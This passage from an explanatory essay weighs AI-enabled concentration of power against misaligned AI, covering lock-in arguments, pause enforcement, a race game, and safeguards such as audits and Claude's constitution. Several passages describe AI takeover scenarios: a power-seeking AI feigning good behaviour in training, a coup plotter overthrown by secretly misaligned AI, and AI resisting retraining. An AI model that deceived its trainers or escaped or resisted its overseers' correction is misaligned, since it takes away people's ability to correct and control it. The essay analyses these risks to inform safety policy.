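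No totalitarian regime has come close to that. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked what had ended them. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China changed from within after Stalin and Mao died, because the next leaders did not want to continue the terror, which had threatened them too. Caplan thought free countries also weakened totalitarian ones by showing people that life elsewhere was better. North Korea has passed power through three generations of one family, so succession doesn't always bring reform, but every regime with a human ruler faces that risk.

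Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. The estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and 25 per cent if only one country remained. This does not conflict with Torges's estimate, which covers a much broader outcome, since 25 people could control the future without running a totalitarian state. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a LessWrong post, gives a more than 50 per cent chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy by default. That figure deserves less weight than the other two because it accompanies the author's own simulation of how fast AI displaces workers, and the post itself predicts that it will prove wrong in specific ways.

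Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that AI could remove both of the weaknesses Caplan identified. In their view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

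A regime would first have to preserve its aims. Each generation reads a constitution differently, even when the text is copied exactly. An AI system could store a detailed model of what the founders wanted, along with the text, and apply it to cases they never considered. The regime could also correct storage errors by comparing copies. Suppose it keeps three copies of a file, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of an error at any given point between checks. If the majority version replaces any copy that differs, an error survives only when at least two copies go wrong at the same point, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance is about one in 100 million.

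The regime would then need supporters whose loyalty never wavered. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that AI could provide them. The regime could use copies of one AI system, compare each copy with the original, and reset any that had drifted. Even if the founders died, no heir would need to take over. Finally, the regime would need enough economic and military strength to defeat every outside threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that with no competing states, the constitution of a world government could last for an extremely long time.

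This argument is about what is technically possible. It does not establish that anyone will reach the starting point, and its final step depends on having no serious rivals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers one outcome in which obstacles slow AI progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. Nuclear weapons make dominance harder still. A country with missiles hidden on submarines could retaliate even against a much stronger attacker, unless the attacker's AI could find the submarines or stop the missiles. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy, so deterrence may not protect weaker states forever.

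Rulers would also have to want their aims fixed permanently. Someone who had just won control of the world might prefer to stay free to change course, and members of a group of 25 might disagree about what to preserve. The rulers' instructions to the machines could also conflict in situations nobody had foreseen. And rulers would have to trust the machines completely, because a system that preserves a regime's goals would also preserve any hidden flaw or secret loyalty. A cautious ruler might therefore keep some human officials, who could still betray the regime.

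Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency but also gives activists ways to organise and expose corruption. That is a reason to doubt that today's autocracies will become permanent. The argument is weaker for a regime that controls all the most capable AI, because activists would depend on less capable systems, or on systems that reported to the government.

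## How should this risk be weighed against misaligned AI?

Slowing AI development could give researchers time to prevent misalignment, but enforcing the slowdown might itself concentrate too much power. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports capability restraint, which means slowing or stopping AI development to allow time for safety work. He names the concentration of power as one of its main dangers.

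### Stopping AI without owning it

Within one country, the people who decide whether AI development may proceed don't need to hold the technology themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could work the same way. Before taking a potentially dangerous step, a company would submit a safety case, a detailed argument that the step was safe, and officials with no stake in the race would approve or reject it. Companies would keep competing and keep their trade secrets. The regulator could stop them, but it would have no AI workforce of its own to use to seize power.

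Rival states have no neutral official who could judge whether an AI system is safe. If the United States submitted a safety case to an international body with Chinese staff, they would need to see how the system works to judge it, and the US government would assume that anything they saw would reach the Chinese government. Governments could avoid this problem by pooling their secrets in a joint project, or by banning all further development with no procedure for resuming it. Alternatively, one dominant country or bloc could approve its own systems and restrict everyone else's. A joint project or a dominant power would hold both the most capable AI and the authority to forbid it to others.

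Enforcement also has to become more intrusive the longer a pause lasts. Inspectors can find large data centres, but better algorithms let a secret project do more with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, but ruling out secret projects would mean monitoring research worldwide. Carlsmith finds this much scarier than inspecting data centres, and considers a pause of a few years more realistic than one of decades.

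A pause could also help keep power dispersed by giving countries time to adapt their laws and institutions. Splitting oversight between independent bodies and setting an expiry date on their powers would make abuse harder. But power could keep concentrating during a pause, whereas technical knowledge seldom gets worse. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states. Carlsmith declines to rank permanent authoritarianism against misalignment, but says no one can safely ignore it.

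### A race between two countries

Carlsmith gives an example of two rival countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. If only your country rushes, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise the rival shapes the order. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10 per cent, and otherwise the world order is somewhere between what the two countries would have chosen.

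Whether your country should hold back depends on how bad the rival's rule would be. To put numbers on this (they are illustrative and not Carlsmith's), count extinction as 0, your own order as 1, the rival's as v and a shared order as midway between, or (1 + v)/2. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to you. Restraint is worth more if

0.9(1 + v)/2 > 0.5

which means v above about 0.11. Your country should therefore hold back even if it thinks the rival's rule would be only an eighth as good as its own.

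If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.4v, which is never more than 0.4, while getting there first is worth 0.5. So each country does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. But if both countries put v below 0.11, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and may both rush even though both would prefer a joint pause. Exaggerating how bad the rival's rule would be can therefore help cause the race.

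The threshold is higher if a joint pause achieves less. If it cut the chance of extinction only to 40 per cent, v would have to exceed about 0.67. These sums also leave out the risk that whoever enforces the pause uses that power to seize control permanently. With v at 0.5, a pause is worth 0.675 before allowing for this risk. If a seizure is counted as no better than extinction, the pause still beats rushing unless the chance of a seizure is above about 26 per cent. Real leaders may not reason this way. One who doesn't believe in misalignment will see little reason to hold back, whatever the rival does.

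Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody who builds superintelligence with anything like present methods will be able to control it. If they are right, a democracy would gain nothing by building it before a dictatorship does. A joint pause can be the better choice even for someone much less certain than they are. In the example, it is better once the chance of extinction from rushing exceeds 55 per cent, even if the rival's rule would be no better than extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is 5 or 10 per cent has much more reason to care who wins.

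### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

The example equates losing control of AI with extinction, but an AI that took over might leave people alive and even treat them well. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first posted in January 2025, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

Part of the argument concerns how humans and AIs acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it much more closely. But the fair comparison is between an AI and a human who have each seized power. The AI must have escaped its developers' control, but they may still have given it fairly decent aims. The human is likely to be more narcissistic and callous than most people, and could be vengeful or sadistic.

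Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. A ruler whose position was completely secure would have less reason to mistreat anyone. And future AI may learn mainly from automated tasks that reward results, which could give it a drive for efficiency and little interest in anything people value.

Several LessWrong commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought it relied too much on the good behavior of current models. A capable AI that wanted power would behave well in training whatever its aims, because developers reward that. One commenter thought that the paper's argument was right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it turns out to be hard, and that an AI takeover would itself suggest that alignment was hard.

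Another commenter argued that an AI takeover was much more likely to end in extinction than a human one. Few rulers would want everyone dead, the commenter reasoned, because most of what people want beyond physical comfort, from love to having others cower before them, requires other people. The commenter added that extinction is final, whereas people might one day escape a dictatorship. A sceptic replied that past tyrants spared people partly because they needed them, and that a ruler with AI companions might not need them.

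The argument that an AI takeover would be final is persuasive, though weaker if AI could also make a human dictatorship permanent. An AI takeover therefore looks worse on balance, unless Davidson is right that the AI would probably keep decent aims. Good behaviour by today's systems is not enough to show whether it would.

The two kinds of takeover could also happen in sequence. Forethought describes a plotter who stages a successful coup with AI that is secretly misaligned, and then loses power to it. A would-be dictator who understood this danger might hesitate, but might take the chance anyway if they feared that a rival was about to seize power.

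80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover first among the world's problems, but also puts extreme power concentration in its highest-priority group, partly because so few people work on it. When it published its 2025 guide, the organisation knew of only a few dozen people trying to reduce the risk, not all of them full-time, and one public round of grants, worth $4 million. An extra researcher might therefore achieve more on power concentration even if AI takeover is the greater danger. But 80,000 Hours advises most people only to bear the problem in mind for now, because clumsy efforts could backfire, for example if publicity gave ambitious leaders the idea of seizing power.

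### One project or many?

Centralised development means building frontier AI in one national or international project instead of several competing ones. Its advocates hope to end the race between companies, which tempts each to neglect safety, and to protect the AI with government-grade security. Fewer projects also mean fewer chances for a disaster. If five projects each had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41 per cent. The real difference between one project and five would be smaller, because companies use similar methods and would tend to fail together. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided warning against a single dominant project, concedes that dispersed development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

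Hadshar and Davidson weigh these benefits in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and conclude, with great uncertainty, that centralising would probably do more harm than good. It would reduce racing between Western companies, but regulation could achieve some of that too. The international race could get worse, because China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American AI. The outside world would also lose the rival experts best able to expose wrongdoing, and customers would lose the competition that gives them access to good AI.

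A single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would hold once the project was powerful, because keeping them would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". For a first AGI project that might end up as a world government, Forethought favours a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares. The arrangement would expire, and the countries left out would receive benefits and guarantees of sovereignty. This is safer than giving the project to one president, but the members would have to give up their power when the arrangement ended.

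Open release of models is the option furthest from centralized control. Mark Zuckerberg argued in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" (2024) that it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Developers can't cut off their critics' access to a model released this way, and outsiders can study it for flaws. But users can train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall it if it turns out to help people make biological weapons. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, so the public can't count on companies to keep sharing their best systems.

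Forethought recommends a level of access between secrecy and open release, depending on the capability. Most people could have AI that gives strategic advice. Tools for finding software flaws would go first to those who defend critical systems. AI for weapons design would stay restricted, but several public bodies would oversee it so that no single person or agency had exclusive use.

### The entente

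In the 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that democracies form an "entente". The coalition would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even autocracies would eventually prefer joining to competing.

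A dominant coalition of democracies is attractive because free countries would set the terms, and Carlsmith notes that it could also use its position to enforce safety rules. But restraint imposed through the military dominance of one country or coalition, even a democratic one, is among the outcomes that worry Carlsmith most. An elected leader who controlled that much military power might not remain accountable. A rival that expected permanent defeat might attack or sabotage the coalition before its lead became decisive.

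The physicist Max Tegmark made a more basic objection in "The Hopium Wars" (2024). He argued that developers were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the entente would start a suicide race that everyone would lose once anyone built AGI. He proposed instead that each country restrict its own companies to AI tools that people could control. The entente therefore makes sense only if democracies can get far enough ahead to slow down before the most dangerous step, and are then willing to do so. Racing may not give them a large enough lead for a long delay.

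### Safeguards

Some measures reduce both risks. Forethought's coup report recommends that developers let independent auditors search models for secret loyalties, with access to the training data and code. An auditor who can find a loyalty planted by an executive is more likely to find an aim that nobody intended. The report also recommends security measures that apply to even the most senior staff. Separate teams would control different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and each finished model would have a digital fingerprint that reveals later tampering.

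Governments would write these duties into contracts and laws. They would buy military AI from several suppliers, forbid its use for partisan ends and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. Legislators from all major parties would learn what the most advanced systems could do. A determined leader could try to remove these rules, but Forethought argues that no one could cancel all of them alone, and that many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. Leaders who don't know which of them will gain the most power also have a reason to agree on limits now.

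Another safeguard is to train AI to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Carlsmith helped to write, describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed. Claude should refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. In the most flagrant cases, Claude must never help. In other cases, it has to judge whether those seeking power are acting openly, by fair means and subject to checks such as courts and elections.

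This kind of training can fail. Forethought warns that users may find ways around refusals, and that parts of a plot can look like ordinary lobbying or security work. And according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, the constitution does not govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the US Defense Department, where an AI's refusal to obey an illegal order could matter most.

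Refusing orders also conflicts with accepting human oversight. If Claude always let its overseers retrain it, they could train it to stop refusing. If it resisted retraining, nobody could correct it when its values were wrong, and developers can't yet reliably check an AI's values. Anthropic's compromise is to treat Claude as a conscientious objector. It may decline an order and explain why, but it may not lie, sabotage work, escape or try to prevent Anthropic from retraining it or shutting it down.

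This obligation covers only legitimate oversight. If thieves steal the model, or a faction inside Anthropic bypasses its official procedures, Claude need not support their attempts to control it. That helps against a rogue executive, but much less if Anthropic approves something terrible through its official procedures. Letting Claude decide when Anthropic had lost its legitimacy would give Claude the independence that oversight exists to limit. Even peaceful refusal could become a form of power if AI did most of a country's work, since a mistaken refusal might paralyse a lawful government. Anthropic acknowledges the tension and says it may be approaching the issue in the wrong way.

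Forethought's security measures would ease the problem by limiting what the people who retrain a model can do on their own. If every change needed approval from separate teams and an outside auditor, Claude could accept correction without becoming one person's tool. A leader who wanted an obedient version would once again need other people's help to get it.
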